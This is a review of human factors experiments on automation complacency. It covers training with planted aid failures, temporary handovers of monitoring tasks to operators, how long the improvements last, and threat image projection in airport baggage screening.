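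The warned students had heard that the aid could fail and had then watched it handle all ten faults. In a sense, then, the experiment compared experience that supported the warning with experience that undermined it. The comparison is still realistic, because most instructors demonstrate a new system by showing it working.

Students exposed to misses in training may also have learned that these researchers plant misses, which is a lesson about the experiment rather than about automation. The aid missed two of 10 faults in training and two of 14 in the test, so the miss rate they had learned to expect was roughly right. The same expectation would be wrong nearly every day for an operator whose aid misses one fault a year.

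### One function at a time

Exposure to failures did not make the students suspicious of the aid in general. When the aid diagnosed a fault, both groups opened about 60% of the displays they needed to verify the diagnosis. The aid's diagnosis of the last fault was wrong, and 74% of the students ordered the repair it called for. These commission errors were split almost equally between the two groups. Students who made an omission error were no more likely than the others to make a commission error.

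A companion experiment from the same laboratory had found the opposite pattern. It used the same kind of simulation, but the aid gave wrong diagnoses in training instead of missing faults. In the test, trainees who had experienced the wrong diagnoses verified the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned. But Bahner and colleagues report that these trainees did not check the system more while the aid was silent.

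| Failures met in training | Checking while the aid is silent | Checking of the aid's diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed faults | Increased | No change |
| Wrong diagnoses | No change | Increased |

The entry for checking during silence after wrong diagnoses is the weakest of the four because it comes from an exploratory analysis. The experiment with missed faults followed up on that analysis, and the researchers predicted the experiment's main results, including the lack of any effect on commission errors. The prediction of no effect deserves less credit than the others because an experiment with 23 people will often miss a real effect.

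Bahner and colleagues conclude that people judge each function of an aid separately. This is sensible, because a system can be poor at detecting faults but excellent at diagnosing the ones it detects.

Alternatively, trainees may learn a routine rather than a judgment about which function is untrustworthy. To catch a missed fault, a person has to keep scanning every subsystem when nothing seems wrong, while catching a wrong diagnosis means opening particular displays after an alarm and comparing their readings. Practicing one routine gives little practice in the other. A convincing demonstration of a miss might be enough to teach trainees which function is untrustworthy, but to learn a routine they have to search for the fault themselves.

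However, Muir and Moray found in an experiment on trust, published in 1996, that distrust of one function spread to others. Bahner and colleagues contrast this result with their own. Both results could be right if a general feeling of distrust spreads easily but checking habits do not. A trainee may say that she no longer trusts the system and still change only the checks that would have caught the failure she experienced. A single kind of failure can likewise affect reliance and compliance differently.

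Courses meant to reduce omission errors should therefore include misses. Bahner and colleagues recommend exposing trainees to failures of each automated function, not just one. A trainer could easily leave out misses, because wrong advice is much easier to demonstrate. A class can see wrong advice on the screen and discuss it, whereas nothing appears to happen during a miss. A course full of bad recommendations might make people properly sceptical but no more likely to check what the aid hasn't flagged. To teach with a miss, the trainer has to wait until the miss is over, then go back and show where the evidence was.

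The misses may also need to vary. People who hold separate expectations about detection and diagnosis might also hold separate ones for gas leaks and faulty sensors. If every planted miss were an oxygen leak, trainees might learn to watch only the oxygen. The Berlin experiments did not test this, but varying the misses would take a trainer very little effort.

### Later training experiments

In *Experience of automation failures in training*, Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) trained 45 people for three and a half hours in a process-control simulation with an automated aid. The aid worked perfectly for some trainees, missed faults for others, and gave wrong diagnoses for the rest. A week later, everyone worked with an aid that failed in both ways.

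Wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than misses did, and people who had trained with missed faults accepted wrong diagnoses at a very high rate. If experiencing failures affected only the function that failed, these people should have done no better with wrong diagnoses than anyone else. The very high rate may mean that training with misses makes people trust diagnoses more, which would be worse than having no effect. Trainees have good reason to believe the diagnoses of an aid that misses some faults but correctly names every fault it detects. A trainer who adds misses to a course should therefore keep wrong diagnoses in it too.

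Sauer and colleagues also found that the groups' different levels of trust in the aid converged during the test, but trust is a poor guide to whether people are still checking. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) showed this with 88 engineering students and a newer version of the life-support simulation. For half of the students, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, then diagnosed either five or 20 faults correctly before giving another wrong diagnosis at the end. The other students worked on the same schedule without the early failure.

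Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Among students on the longer schedule, those who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4% of the displays they needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. This difference did not shrink as their trust returned, so people can evidently regain confidence in an aid and still keep checking it.

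At the final wrong diagnosis, nine of the 44 students who had not experienced an earlier failure followed the aid's advice, compared with two of the 44 who had experienced one. The difference is statistically significant, but it would not have been if one more exposed student had made the error. The experiment supports the general idea that experiencing a failure changes behaviour, but these were commission errors, so it doesn't show that an early miss would prevent later omissions.

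Reichenbach and colleagues explain the results with two feedback loops. In the first, each time the aid is right, trust rises a little and checking seems less worthwhile. Skipping a check usually has no bad consequences, which encourages the person to skip another. In the second, a failure lowers trust and makes checking seem more worthwhile. A single failure has a much larger effect than a single success. The loops may also help explain why warnings are so weak. A warning gives people a reason to check at the start of a session, but it doesn't stop the first loop.

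Under this explanation, a longer run of correct diagnoses should have made students more careless, but it had no significant effect on commission errors. Among the students with no early failure, six of 22 followed the wrong advice after five correct diagnoses, and three of 22 did after 20. This difference could be chance, but it gives no sign that carelessness built up over the session.

The students in this experiment were also much harder to mislead than those in 2008. Even without an early failure, about four in five rejected the wrong diagnosis, whereas about three quarters of the 2008 students accepted one. The later students had to pass a test in handling faults by hand before taking part, and they opened over 90% of the relevant displays, compared with 60% in 2008. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the comparison is rough, but good manual skills may protect people from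 wrong diagnoses as much as planted failures do. This is compatible with the poor results of simple practice in reducing complacency, because refuting a diagnosis takes far more skill than noticing a gauge in the red.

Eleven students followed the wrong advice at the end, although five of them had opened all the displays they needed to reject it. The researchers stopped the simulation at that point and asked the students what they had seen. Four of the five could not report it correctly, and three of these said that the nitrogen flow had been normal when it had been much lower. Like the participants who overlooked failures on a superimposed display, they had looked at the information without taking it in.

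After a planted failure, asking trainees what the reading was would therefore be better than asking whether they had checked it. The same question could be useful after a miss, because a trainee who never opened the right display needs different help from one who opened it and saw nothing wrong.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

The 2010 review states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This seems to contradict an experiment in which 80% of students warned of automation failures made an omission error, compared with 18% of students who experienced failures in training. Manzey co-authored both, so he can hardly have overlooked the experiment when writing the review.

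The contradiction is smaller if "training" means telling people about the problem. Skitka's lesson on automation bias did this, and it had no detectable effect on omission errors. But the same lesson reduced commission errors by about a third, so if the review's wording means that training is useless, it is too pessimistic about commission errors.

The results also support "reduced" rather than "prevented". Two of the 11 exposed students made an omission error at each miss in the test, even though they had experienced two misses and received feedback from an experimenter earlier that day. An employer who needs people to catch every fault the automation misses could not rely on failure exposure alone.

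Researchers also define automation bias differently. The review, like Skitka, uses the term for both omission and commission errors. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) studied the first failure after a run of correct automation. They associated automation bias with incorrect advice and complacency with missing advice. By these definitions, the exposed students became less complacent but showed as much automation bias as everyone else. This is consistent with the review, but it is not a reason to give up on training people to notice misses.

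There is still little evidence that exposing trainees to automation failures reduces omission errors. The clearest result comes from about 21 engineering students, whom the researchers tested on the day of their training. Even so, a trainer with an hour would probably do better to let the aid miss two faults and then show trainees what they overlooked than to lecture on automation bias. A short lesson is still worth adding for its effect on commission errors.

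## Does giving the monitoring task back to a person for a while help?

Unlike training with failures, which happens before someone starts a job, adaptive task allocation happens while they are doing it. Suppose an aid has monitored a row of boiler gauges since the start of a night shift. At midnight, the operator gets a message that the aid has stopped and she must watch the gauges herself. Ten minutes later, the aid takes over again and she returns to her other work. The interruption is meant to help her notice more of the problems the aid misses after that.

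Engineers originally wanted adaptive automation to manage workload in military cockpits by helping overloaded pilots and returning tasks to pilots with time to spare. Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, pointed out that hardly anyone had tested the claims about it. The idea has since attracted interest outside aviation. In a research letter, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, lists complacency among the problems that adaptive automation might reduce.

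### What sets off the handover

A system needs a rule for when to switch a task between the automation and the operator. The simplest is a schedule based on a model of how people behave. If people usually stop watching an automated gauge after about 20 minutes, a designer can have the system return the task to every operator at around that point. But a schedule doesn't adjust for individual operators, some of whom may still be monitoring well.

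A system can instead measure the person's performance and act when it drops. Parasuraman and colleagues note that this rule always reacts after the event, and that someone who supervises a highly automated system may do too little for the system to measure. Omission errors are also hard to measure because the system can't tell that a person overlooked an event if the aid failed to detect it too. In an experiment, the researcher scripts the malfunctions and can count how many the person misses. At work, somebody would have to plant test events or wait for real misses to be discovered.

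Physiological signals, such as heart rate or the brain's electrical activity, can be measured continuously, even when nothing is happening. In principle they could show that attention is flagging before the person misses anything. Their usefulness depends on how closely they track attention, which varies between people and tasks.

Designers can also tie the change to critical events, such as new targets on a radar display. That suits emergencies, but an event the aid misses can't trigger the change.

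### Ten minutes with the gauges

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether temporarily returning the monitoring task to people would improve their monitoring afterwards. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions of the kind of flight simulation used in the 1993 complacency experiment. Automation again monitored the engine gauges while participants did the other tasks by hand.

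One group took over the engine gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, after 40 minutes under automation. The researchers called this group model-based because everyone in it got the task back when a model predicted poor monitoring. In a second group, participants got the task back only if their monitoring up to then had fallen short of a criterion. For the control groups, the gauges stayed automated throughout the experiment.

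Most of the numbers come from two conference papers, evidently about the same experiment, collected in Morrison's *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (1993). The 18 participants were not pilots. If the researchers divided them evenly, each of the three groups had six. The criterion was detecting 57% of the automation misses.

In the first 40 minutes, the three groups caught an average of only about 35% of the misses. In the ten minutes after automation resumed, the two groups that had taken over the gauges caught about 60%, compared with roughly 30% for the control group. The gap narrowed over the next half hour. According to Morrison's overview of the research, monitoring declined after the handover at about the same rate as at the start. The experiment ended 40 minutes after automation resumed, so it can't show when the advantage would have disappeared.

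One of the two papers describes four sessions, while the other, like the 1996 article, describes three. One also gives a figure of 62% for the adaptive groups, which could be their detection rate after the handover or the size of their improvement. If 62% is the detection rate for the whole 40 minutes, it is hard to reconcile with a rate that began at 60% and then fell.

Doubling the detection rate is a large effect, but even at their best the participants overlooked four in ten automation misses. In a related experiment, people who monitored the same kind of gauges by hand caught more than 75% of malfunctions. The handover therefore briefly closed perhaps two thirds of the gap between monitoring with automation and monitoring without it.

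The researchers also tested experienced pilots, who performed better from the start. In one comparison, eight pilots detected about 70% of malfunctions by hand and about 55% of those that the automation missed. In a separate test, pilots who took back the gauge monitoring for one ten-minute block monitored significantly better afterwards than pilots who did not. Accountability, by contrast, made no significant difference when researchers assigned it to professional pilots.

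### Why might a handover work?

Ten minutes of reading the gauges by hand more likely restored participants' habit of scanning than refreshed their knowledge of the raw signals. They monitored much better as soon as they had the task back, so, as in the earlier experiments, they probably hadn't lost the ability to read a gauge. During the manual period, a participant has to keep moving her eyes between the tracking target and the gauges, and she may keep doing so for a while after the automation takes over.

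Practice alone explains the results less well. A skill gained through practice should last for the rest of the session, but this improvement began to fade within half an hour. Practice alone has also failed to overcome complacency in other experiments.

The handover may have been just a reminder, which is harder to rule out. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), another report in the same Navy-sponsored series, gives the instructions for an experiment with the same three tasks. Participants were told that automation would do the monitoring, so they should focus on tracking and fuel management, but that they still had to catch anything the automation missed. If the 1996 participants heard something similar, taking over the gauges would have partly reversed that instruction by reminding them that the gauges mattered, and people tend to forget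 reminders within the hour.

Monitoring by hand may also have led participants to expect more malfunctions when the automation returned, because they had dealt with every malfunction themselves, including those the automation would normally have handled without their noticing. But in the 1992 report, participants with a consistently poor aid monitored no better than those with a good one, which counts against this explanation.

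Two extra groups would do much to distinguish between these explanations. One would use the automation throughout, but halfway through the second session they would see a prominent message telling them to watch the gauges closely for the next ten minutes. If they improved as much as those who took over the task, a reminder would be enough. The other group would get ten extra minutes of manual monitoring before the first session. If practice explains the result, these participants should catch more of the automation's misses from the start. If neither group matched the handover groups, a revived habit of scanning would be the most likely explanation.

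Parasuraman and colleagues don't describe either group, and their control participants continued with the automation. The gap matters in practice because a message takes almost no time or effort, whereas a handover takes the aid away for ten minutes. Skitka's "Verify" reminder doesn't fill this gap because it never appeared while the aid was silent.

### Attempts to repeat the result

The 1990s experiments used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, NASA software that shows the three flight tasks on one screen. In *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013) compared an updated version with the original and also tested the handover again.

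One experiment had 60 participants, randomly assigned to five groups. Four groups each used a different combination of old or new software and an old cathode-ray or modern flat screen, and got the monitoring task back in the middle of the experiment. The fifth group used the old software on the old screen and never got the task back. Returning the task to participants had no significant effect on the percentage of automation failures they detected, but the choice of software did.

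Only one of the four handover groups used the same equipment as the control group, so the cleanest comparison is between those two. If the groups were equal in size, each had 12 people, and a comparison that small could miss a moderate benefit. But an effect visible with about six people per group in the early experiment should have been easier to see with 12. Either that experiment's estimate was too high, as is often the case in small experiments with striking results, or the benefit depends on details such as how the gauges look on the screen. Both possibilities are reasons to doubt that the method would help as much with different equipment.

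An earlier study had cast doubt on the effect. In *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, Jones (2007) gave 27 undergraduates repeated five-minute periods of manual monitoring, separated by roughly 20 minutes of automation. Another 27 had no manual periods. The automation was 30%, 60% or 90% reliable, with nine students from each group at each level. Students detected more malfunctions and responded faster during manual monitoring, but the improvement did not carry over once the automation resumed.

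| Study | Manual period | Detection once automation resumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parasuraman and colleagues (18 people in the early account) | 10 minutes, once | About 60%, against 30% for the control group, then a narrowing gap |
| Jones (54 people) | 5 minutes, repeated | No carry-over |
| Stader and colleagues (60 people) | Once, mid-experiment | No significant effect |

Perhaps five minutes is too short to re-establish a habit of scanning. Jones chose that length to find out whether a minimal interruption would be enough. The result also makes the reminder explanation a little less likely, since students get the same reminder to attend to the gauges from a five-minute return as from a ten-minute one. If reminders were all that mattered, some of the benefit should have remained. However, students who get the task back on a regular schedule may learn that they can relax in between, which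 would cancel out the effect of a reminder.

Returning the task more often had worked better in the early experiments. In one paper in Morrison's collection, a group took over the gauges twice, in the fifth and eighth of twelve ten-minute blocks. Overall, these participants monitored significantly better after the first return than before it. Jones's students took over more often but for shorter periods, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

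Mustapha Mouloua, the second author of the 1996 article, also supervised Jones's dissertation and was one of Stader's co-authors, so the disappointing results did not come from outsiders who misunderstood the method. On this evidence, a handover can improve monitoring afterwards, but not reliably.

### Looking more without noticing more

Avril, Navarro and colleagues (2020), in *Return to Manual Control After Monitoring Automated Systems*, recorded where 80 students looked while using the updated task battery for 90 minutes, with automation at one of four levels of reliability. Some students monitored manually in two of the sessions, while the others had automation throughout. The manual sessions affected how long students looked at the automated task. Students also looked at it for longer when the automation never worked than when it always did.

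Time spent looking is useful evidence about attention and could help test whether a handover revives scanning. But it doesn't measure how many events people miss, because people can look without noticing, as the superimposed-display experiment showed.

Much of the other research on adaptive automation is even less directly about omission errors. In a study of air traffic control, Hilburn estimated people's mental workload from their pupil size under manual, automated and changing arrangements. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, examined workload, the detection of changes, and situation awareness (knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next). Such studies may show that adaptive automation makes a job more manageable or easier to keep track of, but a person who is comfortable and generally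 well informed can still fail to notice a gauge that the aid has missed.

A designer who reads that adaptive automation improves performance should therefore check which measure of performance improved. The case for using it to reduce omission errors depends on the few experiments that counted how many automation failures people missed after the task returned to the automation. Neither of the two later experiments found a lasting improvement.

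### Does the choice of trigger matter?

In the 1996 experiment, the scheduled and the performance-based handovers produced about the same benefit. This is weak evidence that a simple schedule works as well as a system that measures each person, because the two groups received nearly the same treatment. Participants caught only about 35% of automation misses on average before the handover, and the criterion for keeping the automation was 57%. Most people in the performance-based group must have fallen below it and taken over the gauges at the same time as everyone in the scheduled group.

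Measuring each person would be more useful where people differ a lot in how well they monitor. About half of Skitka's 144 students made no omission errors, and a good measure would have spared them the interruptions that a schedule would have imposed on everyone.

A follow-up experiment in Morrison's collection compared three ways of returning the task to people. One group always got the task back in the fifth block, a second got it back only after poor monitoring, and a third could refuse the handover when the system proposed it. In the preliminary analysis, the benefits again lasted for several blocks, but no group had a clear advantage.

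Leaving handovers entirely to operators is unlikely to prevent omission errors, because an operator who has stopped thinking about the gauges has nothing to prompt her to ask for them back. *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) describes a pilot study in which the computer took over a monitoring task when people were struggling, and it was up to them to take it back. They relied heavily on the automation, which suggested to Montgomery that they tended not to take the task back. Giving operators some say over handovers is still appealing, because people dislike having tasks forced on them.

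Tired people may also fail to use automation when it could help them. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, participants could hand a task to the automation when they wanted help. Late in a session of about 100 minutes, the people who were managing their fuel badly rarely did so.

In Montgomery's experiments, participants controlled the water levels in two reservoirs while watching for events on two other displays. When their performance fell below a threshold, the computer took over one of the monitoring tasks. In the 1996 experiment, people who monitored poorly got more to do instead. Both responses are reasonable, because an overloaded person needs fewer tasks, while a person whose attention has drifted from an automated task may need it back. A low score alone doesn't show which problem a person has, so a badly designed trigger could give another task to somebody who is already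 overloaded.

Physiological triggers have produced mixed results. Lagu's *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems* compared heart rate with measured performance as a trigger, and a complete transfer of the task with a partial one. Adaptive allocation reduced errors overall, but people made nearly 114% more errors when heart rate triggered a partial transfer than they did under the other combinations. Those other combinations, including heart rate with a complete transfer, didn't differ significantly from one another. A noisy signal may do more harm when it leaves people unsure which parts of a task are theirs, though the experiment did not test that explanation. The study also measured errors in general, rather than failures to notice what an aid had missed.

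*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, compared a system that switched automation on and off according to brain activity with one that participants controlled themselves. Participants had to detect the failures of an automated monitor, but only the tracking task switched between them and the automation. The design can therefore show whether relief from tracking affects monitoring, but not whether returning the monitoring task to people helps.

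### What switching does to performance

Each handover of a task interrupts someone. People could perform worse just after taking a task back because they have lost track of what was happening, and they could also keep responding to a task after it has returned to the automation.

The Navy-sponsored reports of 1991 and 1992 found little sign of the first problem. Parasuraman and colleagues had 24 non-pilots perform the three flight tasks in ten-minute blocks. They did everything by hand in the first block, had one task automated in the second, and did everything by hand again in the third. Each person repeated this cycle four times. While one task was automated, people did better on the other two. When they took the automated task back, they did no worse than before it was automated. Across all the measures, they did 3.75% better on average.

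The reports appear to describe the same 24 people, so they count as one experiment. That experiment also has limited bearing on omission errors, because while a task was automated, participants only had to remember small deviations in how the automation performed it and report them afterwards, and nothing went wrong if they overlooked one. They recalled about half of the deviations in tracking, 40% in monitoring and 25% in fuel management.

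Automating a task helped less as people gained practice, and in the later cycles the advantage was generally no longer significant. Ten minutes of automation may also be too short for people to lose track of the task. The experiment shows that switching a task between a person and automation every ten minutes does little harm, at least in this simulation, but it is weaker evidence about taking over after several hours.

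Switching a task between person and computer more often may make performance worse. In another experiment from Morrison's collection, people could automate the tracking task for two minutes at a time whenever they liked, and did so three to ten times in 20 minutes. In other sessions, the computer imposed a pattern of switches copied from another participant. Performance fell on all three measures as the number of switches rose, though switching seemed to do less harm when people controlled it.

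This analysis was preliminary, and the cause is uncertain. In the sessions where people chose when to use the automation, those who were struggling may have used it more often. The sessions that copied another person's pattern of use could test this explanation, because the pattern reflected that other person's difficulties, but the early account doesn't report their results separately.

Some of Montgomery's participants responded to the gauges when the computer was already handling them, which she called mode errors. These were more common when the computer took over the task than when people handed it over themselves, and especially common when the computer controlled changes in both directions. In a second experiment, the computer signaled that a change was due and let the operator carry it out, and mode errors fell. Such errors are harmless in a simulation, but the opposite confusion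 could cause an omission error if an operator believes the computer is still monitoring gauges that it has just handed to her.

The last 20 minutes of the 1992 report's reliability experiment suggest how bad that confusion could be. The researchers switched the automation off without telling anyone, and a green "OK" light stayed on. Participants who had worked for 100 minutes with an aid of constant reliability began to catch more malfunctions, but they never did as well as those whose aid had varied in reliability, although both groups had monitored equally well by hand beforehand. A system that returns a task has to make the change obvious, and asking the operator to press a button to accept the task would be a sensible precaution.

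Even when a handover is well announced, more malfunctions can be missed while the person has the task. Suppose 16 malfunctions occur every ten minutes and the aid catches 14 of them, like the better aid in the 1992 report. A person who notices 30% of the aid's misses will leave 1.4 malfunctions undetected in ten minutes. If she takes over completely for ten minutes and catches 75%, she will miss four, which is 2.6 more. If she then notices 60% of the aid's misses instead of 30%, she will miss 0.6 fewer every ten minutes. She would need about 43 minutes at that rate to make up for the extra misses, and in the 1996 experiment the improvement was already fading by then.

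If a poor aid catches only nine of the 16, however, it leaves seven for the person, who misses about five of them at a detection rate of 30%. She would miss fewer by watching the gauges herself, even before counting any later benefit. So a complete handover makes most sense when the aid is bad and least when it is good enough for people to stop checking it. A designer could avoid much of the loss by leaving the aid running silently during the manual period, ready to step in if the person does not respond within a few seconds.

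## How long do the gains last, and can they be renewed on the job?

The improvement after a ten-minute handover was fading within half an hour, so it would be of little use on an eight-hour shift. Even a remedy that lasts the whole shift could fail later. An operator may lose the benefit during two weeks' leave, or she may gradually conclude, over a year of daily work with an aid that misses nothing, that there is nothing to look for.

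Gains can last through a single session, over days or months, or through long stretches in which the aid does not fail. Lasting over days or months depends mainly on memory, while lasting through stretches without failures depends on what people conclude from the aid's record. A pilot may still remember a simulator failure clearly after five years but have stopped checking the gauge, because every day without a fault is evidence that checking is unnecessary.

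Nearly all the evidence is about whether gains last within a single session. Skitka's accountable students remained accountable until they finished, so their results can't show what happens after accountability ends. The students who trained with automation that missed faults were tested the same day. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell waited a week before testing, but their main results concerned wrong diagnoses rather than misses.

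Even less research has tested whether the gains last. In the handover experiments, the automation missed malfunctions throughout. Among the experiments on remedies, only those from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin included a run of correct operation long enough to be informative, and the longest run covered 20 faults in two hours.

### The first failure and the next one

The first-failure effect implies that people can learn something from one failure and still know it at the next. The Berlin students who had only been warned about misses made far fewer omission errors at the second miss than at the first. Everyone faced the two misses in the same order, so the second could have been easier to spot. But the students who had trained with misses did equally well on both, which makes this explanation less likely.

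Another Berlin experiment avoids the problem by comparing different people at the same point in a session. Reichenbach and colleagues published it in 2010, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report it again as the second of two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Both papers have the same 88 students and the same table of errors, so they count as one piece of evidence.

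Students who had already seen the aid fail once were less likely to follow its wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. This is evidence of a first-failure effect for commission errors. The aid announced every fault in this experiment, so nobody could make an omission error.

Some older results don't fit the effect well. Participants with a steady aid in the 1993 flight simulation, like Skitka's students, kept overlooking events after the aid had already missed some. They may never have found out about many of those misses. An operator may work through several failures without noticing them, and so keep the habits she had before the first one.

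An operator with a very good aid may go her whole career without seeing it fail. Slides from a National Academies event call such failures black swans, so rare that the typical user never encounters one. For most of these operators, only their performance at the first failure will ever matter, and ordinary experience with the aid won't improve it.

### Why trust recovers

A failure usually reduces people's trust in an aid, and that trust takes time to recover. In the thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. A fault continued to affect their trust over several further trials, even after the controller was working again.

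Lee found that people's trust in the controllers, their confidence in their own manual control, and their general leaning towards or against automation together accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much they used the controllers. Trust alone was not enough to account for use, because people who distrust a controller may keep using it if they trust themselves even less. In another of Lee's experiments, people monitored the automation more often when they distrusted it. Muir and Moray likewise found that people monitored automation less the more they trusted it.

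If operators monitor an aid more closely after losing trust in it, their monitoring should decline as trust recovers. Because trust recovers slowly, what they learned from a failure would fade gradually, and it would fade faster if the aid worked well.

This can happen without anybody being careless. Suppose a trainee sees the aid miss two faults out of ten. A standard way to estimate the chance of another miss, the rule of succession, adds one to the number of misses and two to the number of faults:

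estimated miss rate = (misses + 1) / (faults + 2)

The trainee's initial estimate of the aid's miss rate is 3/12, or 25%. If the aid then handles 100 faults correctly, her estimate drops to 3/112, or 2.7%. After 1,000 it is 0.3%. A colleague who saw the aid handle all ten training faults would start at 8% and end at 0.1%. The trainee still expects three times as many misses as her colleague, but the gap between their estimates has shrunk from 17 percentage points to 0.2, which is hardly enough to keep anyone checking the gauges.

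If the aid really has become that reliable, checking less is sensible and doesn't count as complacency. But operators see a biased sample of its record, because they see every correct alarm and count a miss only if they discover it. The less they check, the more reliable the aid seems. For example, an aid that misses 1% of faults will catch 990 out of 1,000 and miss ten. An operator who has stopped checking, and whom nobody tells about the ten, adds 990 successes and no failures to her count. By the same rule, she now estimates the miss rate at 0.3% instead of 1%.

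### What 20 correct diagnoses did

Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment is the most direct test of whether people check less as their trust in the automation returns. The experimenters told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks, but they ended the short sessions after one block, with five correct diagnoses, and the long sessions after four, with 20. Participants therefore didn't know when their session would end and couldn't be especially careful in the last few minutes.

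Students in the long sessions rated their trust in the aid before each block and at the end. The experimenters mixed this question with 17 others to disguise their interest in the aid. Trust rose over the first three blocks among students who had seen no early failure. Among students who had seen one, trust was still low after five correct diagnoses. It recovered over the next ten but never reached the other group's level. The failure at the end reduced trust in both groups, but less in the group that had already seen one.

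The students who had met an early failure checked slightly more thoroughly from the start, and they kept this up over the two hours as their trust returned. But the other students' checking didn't decline significantly either, so the experiment can't show that an early failure prevents such a decline.

The errors at the end give a less comfortable picture, which the totals for the two groups conceal:

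| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, with no earlier failure | Followed it, after one earlier failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (about half an hour) | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 (about two hours) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the short sessions. After two hours, students who had met an earlier failure did hardly better than those who had not. This is consistent with the lesson wearing off, but the numbers are so small that the change from the first row to the second could easily be chance. The change also came at least as much from fewer errors in the group without an early failure as from more errors in the other group. Manzey and colleagues combine the rows, which is reasonable because session length had no significant effect on errors. But the combined figures, two errors against nine, are weak evidence that the benefit lasts beyond two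 hours, and weaker evidence that it lasts two months.

### Why silence may be harder on habits than alarms

All this checking took place after an alarm, and students knew from training which readings would settle the matter, usually between two and four.

In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 56 students worked out how little they could check and still verify a diagnosis properly. Over time, they opened fewer of the displays that were useful but not essential, while still opening more than 90% of the essential ones.

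Someone watching for an automation miss has no such minimum. If she checks a little less each week, she never reaches a point where cutting further is obviously a mistake. The operators in Lee's experiments and in Muir and Moray's had to monitor continuously running automation, which is closer to this situation than checking a diagnosis is, and they monitored less as their trust grew. The fact that people kept checking in Berlin is therefore weak evidence that protection against omission errors will last.

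People's attention can also fade while they keep opening the displays. Of the 18 students who followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis in the first experiment, 11 had opened every display they needed to reject it. Students who recognised the mistake spent longer on readings that didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who looked at the same readings and accepted the diagnosis did not slow down. In the second experiment, students who had experienced an early failure opened more displays than the others but did not spend detectably longer checking.

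Skill seems to hold up better, at least for a few hours. Students in the first experiment handled faults by hand at the beginning and end. Those whose aid had made the repairs for them did not improve at stabilising the system, while the others did. But they improved at diagnosing faults by hand as much as students who had never had an aid. This is mildly encouraging for omission errors, because noticing and recognising a fault is more like diagnosis than repair.

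Manzey and colleagues warn that these effects develop over months and years in real jobs, while their experiments had to compress them into a couple of hours. They think people may lose more manual skill outside the laboratory. Checking could also decline more there.

### Planting threats in passengers' luggage

If a long run without failures makes people less vigilant, an employer can interrupt it with artificial failures. The idea predates most research on automation. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, quotes the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to improve the work of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

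Airports do this on a large scale. Security screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons and bombs, and almost never find any. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe how threat image projection software works in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). The software adds a fictional threat, which is a prerecorded image of a prohibited item, to the X-ray images of between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was fictional. If it was, she inspects the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. Screeners also learn immediately when they miss a fictional threat.

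The main reason for adding threats is that people miss a higher proportion of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Much of this effect occurs because people become less willing to report a target. A screener who has passed thousands of harmless bags needs to see a more suspicious shape before she will stop the belt. Adding threats should make her more willing to report them, but it may also make her stop more harmless bags.

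The prevalence effect is a particular problem for people who check what a good automated aid hasn't flagged. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent, and its software flags 95 of the frauds with no false alerts. The clerk who checks the remaining payments has five frauds to find, or about one in 2,000. If the bank improves the software until it flags 99, she has one to find in about 9,900. Each improvement leaves her with fewer frauds to catch and makes her more likely to miss any given one.

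Threat image projection makes targets more frequent, gives screeners regular feedback, and makes them accountable. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. If the method works, it will be hard to tell which of these elements is responsible, because they are introduced together.

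Inserting fictional threats also makes accountability for results more practical, because managers no longer have to judge people by a handful of real misses. At the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the software put a fictional threat in 2.9% of bags. Over four years, 728 screeners responded to 1,199,838 of these threats, an average of at least 400 per screener per year, each with a known right answer.

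### Does catching planted threats predict catching real ones?

A screener's score on fictional threats is useful only if it depends more on the screener's ability than on which threats happened to appear. Some are easy to see, and others are nearly hidden behind a laptop. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, advised airports to pool many responses before judging an individual, and to use a large collection of threats representative of the items screeners have to find.

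Buser and colleagues calculated how many responses are needed to measure screeners' performance reliably. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. About 100 planted threats gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that screeners caught fewer than 90% of them on average. When almost all screeners catch almost all threats, the remaining differences in their scores are mostly noise, which may be why Hofer and Schwaninger had found reliability of at most 0.58 for cabin baggage, where scores were high.

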